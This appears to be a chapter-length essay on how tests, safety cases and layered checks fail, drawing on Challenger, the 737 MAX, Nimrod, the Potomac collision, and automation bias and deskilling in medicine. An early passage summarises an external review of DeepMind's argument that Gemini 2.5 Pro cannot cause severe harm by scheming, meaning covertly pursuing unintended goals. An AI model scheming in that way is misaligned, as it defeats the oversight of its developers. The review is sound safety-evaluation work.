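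The example assumes that the reviewer finds both kinds of fault equally well, which may not be true. It also gives the number of unmeasured faults, which no real organisation knows. The practical way to learn about these faults before an accident is to have somebody look for problems the test doesn't cover.

A recent review of an AI safety case shows what external reviewers can find. A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that such harm would require both the stealth of a highly skilled human and the model's awareness of its own situation, and that the model fell short on tests related to these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's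 Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders each spent about a day a week for three months on the argument. They questioned whether severe harm requires that much stealth. Nobody was hiding anything when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, or when erroneous trading code cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders in 2012.

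These accidents show that a single bad change can pass ordinary controls and cause enormous losses. No test of stealth would detect this route to harm, however well DeepMind ran it. Because the accidents involved no scheming, they don't show that a scheming model would succeed. The reviewers could not establish whether the safety case had influenced the decision to deploy the model.

### What a clean record can prove

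Organisations often rely on a simpler score, a run of trials without any failure. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials with no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 0.05. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 3 per cent after 100 trials without failure, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

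The bound is looser than people tend to expect. Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle launch, so 24 had gone before without a disaster. By the rule of three, that record was still consistent with a loss rate of one flight in eight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that another 87 missions then passed without a major accident. Taken alone, those missions lowered the bound to about one in 29, and Columbia was lost on the next flight. Two losses in 113 flights is a rate of about 1.8 per cent, well below both bounds.

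Counting flights also lost information. A flight that came back with eroded O-rings counted as a success, just like one with undamaged rings. Similarly, a trial counts as clean if the test cannot detect the failure that occurred.

The rule applies only to the conditions in which the trials took place. None of the 24 earlier launches was colder than 53°F, so for a launch at 26°F the relevant *n* was zero. With *n* at zero, (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 1 for every value of *p*, so the record could not rule out any failure rate. Any confidence about a cold launch had to come from an argument about how rubber behaves, such as the one the engineers had offered.

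Even a small gap in the sample matters. Suppose a program passes 3,000 trials and its makers announce a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, but 2 per cent of the cases it meets in use are of a type missing from the trials. Because it might fail on all of those, the upper limit on its failure rate in use is 0.98 × 0.1 per cent plus 2 per cent, or about 2.1 per cent, which is 21 times the announced figure. Another 3,000 trials of the same kind would hardly change that limit.

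### Two checks with the same blind spot

The usual remedy for an imperfect check is to add another. Suppose that each of two checks misses 20 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. But suppose there is a share *b* of faults that neither can detect, and that each check independently misses a share *u* of the rest. Then

share that both miss = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *u*².

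If two checks share a blind spot, both miss a share *b* of all faults, and each independently misses a share *u* of the rest. When *b* is 10 per cent and each check misses 20 per cent of all faults, *u* is one in nine. Together the checks miss 11.1 per cent of faults, nearly three times the 4 per cent missed by two independent checks with the same individual miss rates. The difference is *b* × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *u*)², which is zero only if there is no blind spot, the blind spot covers every fault, or the checks catch nothing outside it. Adding a third check of the same type lowers the share missed to 10.1 per cent, whereas three independent checks would miss 0.8 per cent. No number of further checks of the same type can bring the share below 10 per cent.

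A second check with a lower detection rate can therefore be more useful than one with a higher rate, if its errors are independent of the first check's. If the first check misses 20 per cent of faults, adding a reviewer who independently catches only half of all faults reduces the share missed to 10 per cent. Adding a second check that catches 80 per cent but shares the first check's blind spot reduces it only to 11.1 per cent. An organisation that compares the two options by their individual detection rates will choose the less effective one.

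The two O-rings in each joint were a pair of this kind. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board says that NASA wrongly assumed the second would hold if the first failed. Boisjoly warned in his charts that once hot gas had eroded through the first ring, the second was more likely to fail as well, and the cold affected both at once.

NASA's reviews had the same weakness. Before each flight, the contractors certified their parts as ready, and then three levels of NASA management reviewed the certification in turn. The managers at the top depended on the analysis of the engineers at the bottom, and each higher level received a shorter version of it. The Commission found that the paperwork for Challenger's reviews was several inches thick and did not mention the problem with the O-rings.

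## What happened in aviation?

Before an airliner carries passengers, its maker has to predict what could go wrong and how well the pilots would cope. Boeing's prediction for one fault on the 737 MAX was badly wrong. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor showed too steep an angle under those conditions, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the sensor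 still showed a steep angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used the reading from only one.

On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa.

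### A test without the alarms

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing rated this hazard "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major hazard should rarely occur and may reduce the crew's control or add to their workload. The rating determined how strict the requirements were for the design, the crew's procedures and their training.

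The rating depended on what pilots would do. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise an unwanted movement, be able to counter it without exceptional skill or strength, immediately relieve the force on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed these assumptions, which Boeing made for all its models.

Boeing also had pilots try the fault in a simulator. Engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it, and the pilots could see the trim wheel turn, feel the control column get heavier and watch the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the failed sensor behind the movement. On the accident flights, the sensor's false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Those pilots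 had several problems to diagnose instead of one, and most of the signs did not point to the stabiliser.

Running the same test with more pilots would not have helped, because none of them would have had the alarms to deal with.

Three crews encountered the fault in flight, and each responded differently. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew on the same aircraft cut the power to the stabiliser motor, restored it, then cut it again when the problem returned. They landed safely. The next crew kept countering MCAS with the switches on the control wheel until their inputs no longer fully corrected it. The Ethiopian crew apparently cut the power, as Boeing expected, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight recorder data suggest that they later restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

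None of these pilots showed automation bias, since they tried to counter the automated system. Boeing, however, relied on a rating despite contrary evidence, some of it in its own files. According to a 2020 report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS command in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. On the accident flights, the first MCAS movement lasted nine or ten seconds, so a pilot who reacted in four would interrupt it, while one who took longer than ten would react only after it had finished. The simulator result came from one pilot, and Boeing had no duty to share it with the FAA, but it contradicted the assumption behind the rating.

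The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated the flight control function MCAS as a whole. Boeing had designed MCAS for high-speed turns and then extended it to low speeds without consistently updating the safety analyses. The review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for modified aircraft, which requires reassessing the parts that change and the areas they affect. But the rule did not require an analysis of every interaction across the aircraft. The team's chair, Christopher Hart, wrote that complying with every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety".

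### Commercial pressure and delegated certification

The House committee's staff also found that Boeing made these decisions while it was competing with a new Airbus model and making extensive efforts to cut costs and keep the MAX on schedule. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. In 2016, one of these employees raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and the effect of faulty sensor data. The employee did not pass these concerns to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design in response.

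So a qualified person who thought about the design had found two weaknesses that the simulator test missed: the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands. These were the first two safety issues the FAA (2021) listed when it reviewed the aircraft after the crashes.

Commercial pressure and delegation help explain why the warning had no effect, but not why the test was flawed. Boeing made the same assumptions about pilots on every model, with the regulator's permission, so a company in no hurry could have run the same simulation and reached the same rating. A better simulation would not have given the worried employee a safe way to reach the FAA, so an organisation would have to fix both the test and the way employees report concerns.

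The international team did not consider delegation unsafe as long as the regulator stays involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, and the team learned of signs that the Boeing engineers doing the delegated work were under undue pressure. The House staff's report, the NTSB and the international team largely agree on the technical account. The House staff's conclusions about motives are easier to dispute.

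The rating probably contributed to the FAA's ignorance. The House staff point out that the FAA would have looked harder at MCAS if Boeing had classed it as safety-critical. When a rating determines how much scrutiny a system gets, a rating that is too low is also less likely to be corrected.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is meant to be broader than a single test, because it has to consider everything that could make a system unsafe. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod surveillance aircraft had one. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died.

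Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably overflowed from a tank during refuelling and reached a hot-air pipe. The pipework and the refuelling equipment dated from different stages of the aircraft's development, and together they put fuel near a surface hot enough to ignite it.

Three organisations worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, was to identify and assess the hazards, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence was to deal with any that remained. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. At a handover meeting in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished, although it had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 per cent "unclassified". QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports.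 The ministry's team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read them carefully either. It later disposed of the outstanding hazards on grounds that Haddon-Cave found manifestly inadequate.

Haddon-Cave judged that the Nimrod safety case had become a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise because of a general assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after about 30 years of successful flying. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

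The Nimrod's long record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The RAF first fitted the aircraft for air-to-air refuelling in 1982, during the Falklands War, so its earlier years provided no evidence about fuel overflowing during refuelling. The record also included a failure in November 2004, a few months after the handover meeting, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The people responsible for the safety case did not use this opportunity to re-examine what the hot pipes could do to the fuel system.

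In this case, people accepted a finished document in place of the examination it was supposed to record. They were not misled by any single number. The signatures added little assurance because each organisation, like the two clerks with the payment form, could assume that another had done the checking.

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none. He also wanted them to be shorter, and wanted organisations to write them in-house instead of routinely hiring consultants.

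### The collision near Washington

Controllers had been pointing out the danger at Washington's Reagan National Airport for years when, on the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines jet half a mile from the airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was flying down the Potomac River on a charted path called Route 4, and the jet was about to land on runway 33. The NTSB calculated in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) that a helicopter over the eastern bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. The gap was smaller nearer the middle of the river. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

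Several sets of records contained signs of the risk.

| Record | What it contained | What people did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Radar data | 15,214 encounters between airliners and helicopters less than a nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | The FAA did not routinely total them before the accident |
| Automated risk reports | 874 for the area, June 2022 to May 2025 | FAA reviewers classed none as a near midair collision |
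| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | The jet's operator and the controllers' union saw no heightened risk of collision |
| Controllers' proposals | Requests to move or remove part of Route 4, after a near miss in 2013 | FAA management did not adopt them |

The radar total is hard to interpret alone. It covers 1.6 per cent of the airport's commercial flights in the period, and only 85 of the encounters were closer than 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The data also don't show whether the pilots could see each other and had permission to pass. Somebody had to examine where and why the encounters took place. When the FAA mapped similar data after the accident, one of the clusters was at the collision site.

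The automated risk reports came from a program that scores each encounter by how close the aircraft are and how fast they are converging, then sends the most worrying ones to FAA staff. The NTSB found that the staff mostly considered whether anyone had broken a rule. But the route allowed aircraft to pass dangerously close without breaking any. The program flagged a risk and the staff set it aside, so deferring more to the program might have helped.

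Another measure was falsely reassuring. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of nearby traffic and, if a collision seems likely, instructs them to climb or descend. Pilots near Reagan National received 13.9 of these instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. But the system does not give these instructions to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, partly to avoid nuisance alarms, so the rate could not include conflicts between a helicopter at 200 feet and a jet about to land. The jet's crew received a traffic warning about 20 seconds before the collision, but they had been trained not to manoeuvre on a warning alone.

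The tower's controllers understood the danger best but could not remove it. Members of their working group recalled that senior managers never explained why they had rejected the proposals for Route 4. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for ground movements. FAA directors were supposed to review the helicopter routes every year, but the agency could not produce any record of such reviews for the Washington chart.

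Controllers coped by letting helicopter pilots keep clear of other aircraft by sight. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, reports a former manager's testimony that the tower's controllers would "just make it work". The arrangement worked so often that controllers came to rely on it, and complacency about a reliable machine develops in the same way. An Army instructor admitted that he sometimes reported traffic in sight before he had seen it, if he knew it was far away. The NTSB thinks the instructor on the accident flight probably had the same habit. He twice said that he could see the jet, although the crew was unaware of the impending collision.

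The tower's own alarm sounded about 20 seconds before the collision. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it, but a brief transmission from the helicopter blocked the instruction. The same alarm could be heard in 18 of the tower's transmissions during the previous half hour. Homendy cites research estimating that 81 to 87 per cent of these alerts are a nuisance.

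The NTSB put the placement of the route and the FAA's failure to act first in its finding of probable cause, but it also found that errors by the helicopter crew and the tower team helped cause the accident. One of its recommendations is that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. This would make a pattern harder to overlook, but the FAA would still have to act on it by moving the route, and controllers had already identified which route to move.

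### Can pilots still fly by hand?

When automation fails, the crew also need skills they seldom use. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether those skills had faded. Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation, while the researchers graded their performance and asked what they were thinking about.

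The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

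This supports part of Bainbridge's warning, that operators lose the knowledge they need for unusual faults, but suggests that manual skills fade more slowly than she feared. The study was small and compared pilots with one another instead of following them over time, so it can't show that automation caused the weaknesses. A larger experiment found some loss of handling skill as well. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who get fewer chances to practise, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots.

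Since March 2019 the FAA has required American airlines to give pilots simulator training in manual flying, including slow flight, hand-flown departures and arrivals, flight with unreliable airspeed readings, and recovery from stalls and other upsets. European rules have required trainee airline pilots to practise recovering from upsets in a real aeroplane since the end of 2019. Non-binding FAA guidance from 2022 also encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable.

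Most of these exercises concern aircraft handling. The unreliable-airspeed exercise comes closest to the diagnostic problem the MAX crews faced, but pilots who know what the session covers have much less to diagnose. Boeing's simulator test had the same weakness.

### The fall in accident rates

Flying became much safer as automation spread. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes. Engines, navigation, weather forecasting and training also improved over those decades, so the fall does not show how much automation contributed. But it is strong evidence against the claim that automation has made airline flying more dangerous overall. Errors such as shutting down a healthy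 engine after a false fire warning do happen, but they have not outweighed the gains.

The reply also applies to measurement. Airlines now record far more about ordinary flights than they did in the 1970s, and much of the value comes from people who investigate what the records show. Three American programmes illustrate the arrangement:

- The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, takes confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. NASA runs it so that the regulator does not learn who reported, and the FAA may not use the reports in enforcement. Specialists read them, alert the people concerned to urgent problems and put anonymous versions in a public database.
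- Flight operations quality assurance programmes analyse data from the recorders on an airline's own aircraft, including flights on which nothing went wrong.
- The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme combines such data with reports and radar records. It had 42 participating organisations in 2012 and more than 250 in 2024.

Each kind of record makes up for a weakness in the others. A flight recorder might show that aircraft keep descending too steeply towards a certain runway, but a pilot can explain in a report that controllers keep them high to avoid other traffic. Pilots can also report dangers that nobody thought to count. But reports alone are a poor measure of how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. Pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters near Reagan National, while radar showed about 390 encounters a month by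 the broadest definition.

No one has run an experiment that separates the effect of these programmes from that of better aircraft and training, so their share of the improvement is unknown. There is direct evidence on a smaller scale from one helicopter operator near Washington, which changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been triggering collision-avoidance instructions in airliners. It had not known because a helicopter without the collision-avoidance system gets no alert when it triggers one in another aircraft.

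The Army had no comparable programme for its helicopters, and the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Radar data later showed that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on that stretch of Route 4 over 13 months had exceeded the height limit at least once.

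## What happened in medicine?

Doctors who use AI can make the same omission and commission errors as pilots, and several experiments have measured how often they do.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a finding looks. The radiologists saw a suggested grade next to each image and believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, the least experienced radiologists graded 79.7 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong.

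*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used a commercial program instead of an invented one. The program looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in brain arteries that can burst. Nine radiologists, three at each of three levels of experience, read 20 brain scans once with the program and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the program had wrongly marked a healthy stretch of artery. Kim and colleagues counted how often the readers were certain there was no aneurysm at those spots.

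A third experiment used only text. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Half of the estimates were badly wrong.

| Readers | What the researchers counted | Comparison | With wrong AI output |
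|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | Correct grade | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | Correct grade | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | Correct grade | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans, inexperienced | Healthy spot rated certainly normal | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Brain scans, moderately experienced | Healthy spot rated certainly normal | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Brain scans, very experienced | Healthy spot rated certainly normal | 63.3% | 63.3% |
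| Written cases, early trainees | Correct next step for the patient | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Written cases, advanced trainees | Correct next step for the patient | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The comparison column shows readings without AI for the brain scans, but readings with correct AI advice for the mammograms and the written cases. The 60-point fall among inexperienced mammogram readers therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of help from correct ones.

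Experience helped in all three experiments, but by very different amounts. When the suggested grade was wrong, the most experienced mammogram readers still misgraded more than half of the images, whereas wrong marks had no effect on the ratings of the most experienced readers of brain scans. The brain-scan result comes from three people reading ten misleading scans, which is too few to show that specialists are immune. The tasks also differed. A mark on an artery shows the reader where to look, and a specialist may recognise a harmless loop there. To check a suggested grade, the reader has to grade the whole image again. Sánchez proposes that AI helps most when its output is easy to check, but no trial has tested that explanation. In the written cases, the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, so an advanced trainee had a good chance of noticing the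 error.

The aneurysm program also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69 per cent of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. But they recommended unnecessary follow-up more often, asking for a further MRI scan for the healthy spots 21 times out of 30 with the program, compared with 9 times without it.

Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a spot the program had marked, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm, because of possible legal consequences. A radiologist loses nothing by ordering an unnecessary scan, but could be sued for overruling the program when it is right. More training in reading scans would not change this incentive.

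Kim and colleagues tested only false marks, and many of their readers assumed that the program would miss very little. Sánchez describes an experiment on missed cancers, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. Such omission errors may be harder to prevent than false alarms because no mark prompts a second look. The experiment was small and deliberately included more AI errors than a reader would normally meet.

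All of these experiments used artificially high error rates, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. In practice, good programs are wrong less often, which reduces the total harm but may also make doctors less watchful. AI can still improve screening overall, as it did in MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported reading found more cancers than standard reading.

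### Advice from a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

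Doctors who received the original recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors did not lower scores in the other three cases, they lowered scores in the flawed cases by about 28 points on average.

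The trial does not show that the course was useless, because all the doctors had taken it and untrained doctors might have done worse. It also does not show how the doctors would have scored without ChatGPT. A 2026 trial tested nudges as another way to reduce the bias.

Whether advice is wrong may matter more than where it comes from. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. The Greek teachers also deferred to a wrong mark, whichever source it was attributed to.

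Doctors can also benefit little from good advice. In another randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, and those without it 74 per cent. GPT-4 working alone scored 92 per cent. These doctors seem to have made too little use of the chatbot, whereas those in the other trial followed one too readily. Both problems could arise because doctors can't tell good advice from bad. If so, telling them to trust AI less would make them follow less bad advice but also ignore more good advice.

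### Do doctors get worse when the AI is off?

Deskilling means losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on automation for it. The most direct medical evidence for it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

The usual measure of a doctor's performance in colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. The rate depends on how common adenomas are among the patients as well as on the doctor's skill. It can't measure the share of adenomas that the doctor catches, because nobody knows how many the doctor missed.

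Four Polish centres introduced an AI program late in 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

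The study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later group of patients was slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but included more men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the fall remained. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the patients probably still differed in other ways. Zhou also notes that the study did not report withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor inspects the bowel while drawing the camera back. Shorter inspections alone could have lowered the rate.

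The doctors may have had a reason to hurry. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. For example, a doctor who is used to waiting for a mark on the screen might search less actively when no marks can appear. Zhou cites an experiment in which people's eyes moved over less of the image when they used such an AI program.

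An adenoma missed out of habit is as dangerous to the patient as one missed through loss of skill, but habits are easier to reverse. In a published letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a program reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and may attend more to others, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if hospitals do not preserve the skills that doctors need when the program is off or wrong. They recommend regular practice without AI, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Replying to this letter and other criticism, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to establish whether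 the effect is real.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a different measure from the Polish study's. Experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal, a difference that could easily be chance. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had the AI, but after its removal their rate was not significantly different from their starting rate.

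The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may go away once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. But a hospital that adopts AI will normally keep it, so the Polish study better reflects what happens when AI is unavailable for a day.

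The two results also conflict less than they appear to, because a modest decline would be compatible with both. Allowing for differences between patients, the Polish study puts the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure at 0.53 to 0.89 times the earlier odds. For Norway's experienced doctors, the range is 0.76 to 1.12.

A Japanese study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who already had high detection rates continued to improve in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers say that they found no evidence of deskilling, but that studies of it differ too much for definite conclusions. Doctors could also have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill.

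If the Polish effect is real, trials may have overstated the benefit of the AI programs. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors in the comparison groups were also using AI on other patients, and did worse without it as a result, part of that gain would reflect their decline. Zhou cautions that nobody can tell whether this happened without examining how each trial chose its doctors.

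### A headline score for sepsis

When a hospital buys a prediction program, the developer usually provides a score for its performance. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of patient-record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can be fatal. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals deployed the model before anyone had independently evaluated it.

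The score was an AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who will develop sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who will not. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco et al., 2026) combined three independent studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54, hardly better than chance, to 0.72. In one of these studies, of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct (its positive predictive value).

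One possible reason for the gap is that the model used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can score well by repeating that suspicion, which would be of little use to the doctor. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of antibiotic orders among the likely causes of the model's poor performance, along with Epic's definition of sepsis cases and differences between hospitals.

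The doctors and nurses who received the alerts could not easily have discovered the problem. As Sánchez points out, they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge how a model performs across a whole hospital. Somebody had to collect the results for thousands of patients, including those who had triggered no alert. In this case, better measurement exposed a fault that more attentive doctors probably would have missed.

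### What changed with version 2

Epic released a much better second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, and did better at every site and on every measure. With the alert threshold set so that each version caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value rose from 7–14 per cent to 13–26 per cent. Version 2's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered a relevant test or treatment, depending on the site. The results also supported Epic's own AUROC figures for version 2, 0.83 to 0.86. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

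The highest AUROC, 0.92, came from MetroHealth, a large hospital in Cleveland. A board might take this to mean that about nine alerts in ten are right. But the AUROC compares one patient with sepsis and one without, so it takes no account of how rare sepsis is. The positive predictive value does:

positive predictive value = (*p* × *s*) ÷ (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*),

where *p* is the share of patients who develop sepsis, *s* is the detection rate and *f* is the share of other patients who set off an alert. At MetroHealth, *p* was 1.8 per cent, *s* was 60 per cent and *f* was about 4 per cent. Out of 10,000 patients, 180 develop sepsis and the model flags 108 of them. It also flags about 393 of the other 9,820. Only about one flagged patient in five has sepsis, and Wong and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 20 per cent.

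At Oregon Health & Science University the AUROC was lower, at 0.85, but the positive predictive value was higher, at 26 per cent, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The alerts were therefore more trustworthy in Oregon than in Cleveland, the opposite of what someone ranking the two hospitals by AUROC would expect.

Those figures count each patient once. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and a nurse who sees an alert may want to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon. Wong and colleagues also evaluated the individual scores and got very different results for the same model at MetroHealth.

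| What the alert should predict | AUROC | Detection rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis during the visit, counting each patient once | 0.92 | 60% | 20% |
| Sepsis within 4 hours of a particular score | 0.86 | 37% | 2% |
| Sepsis within 12 hours of a particular score | 0.85 | 36% | 5% |
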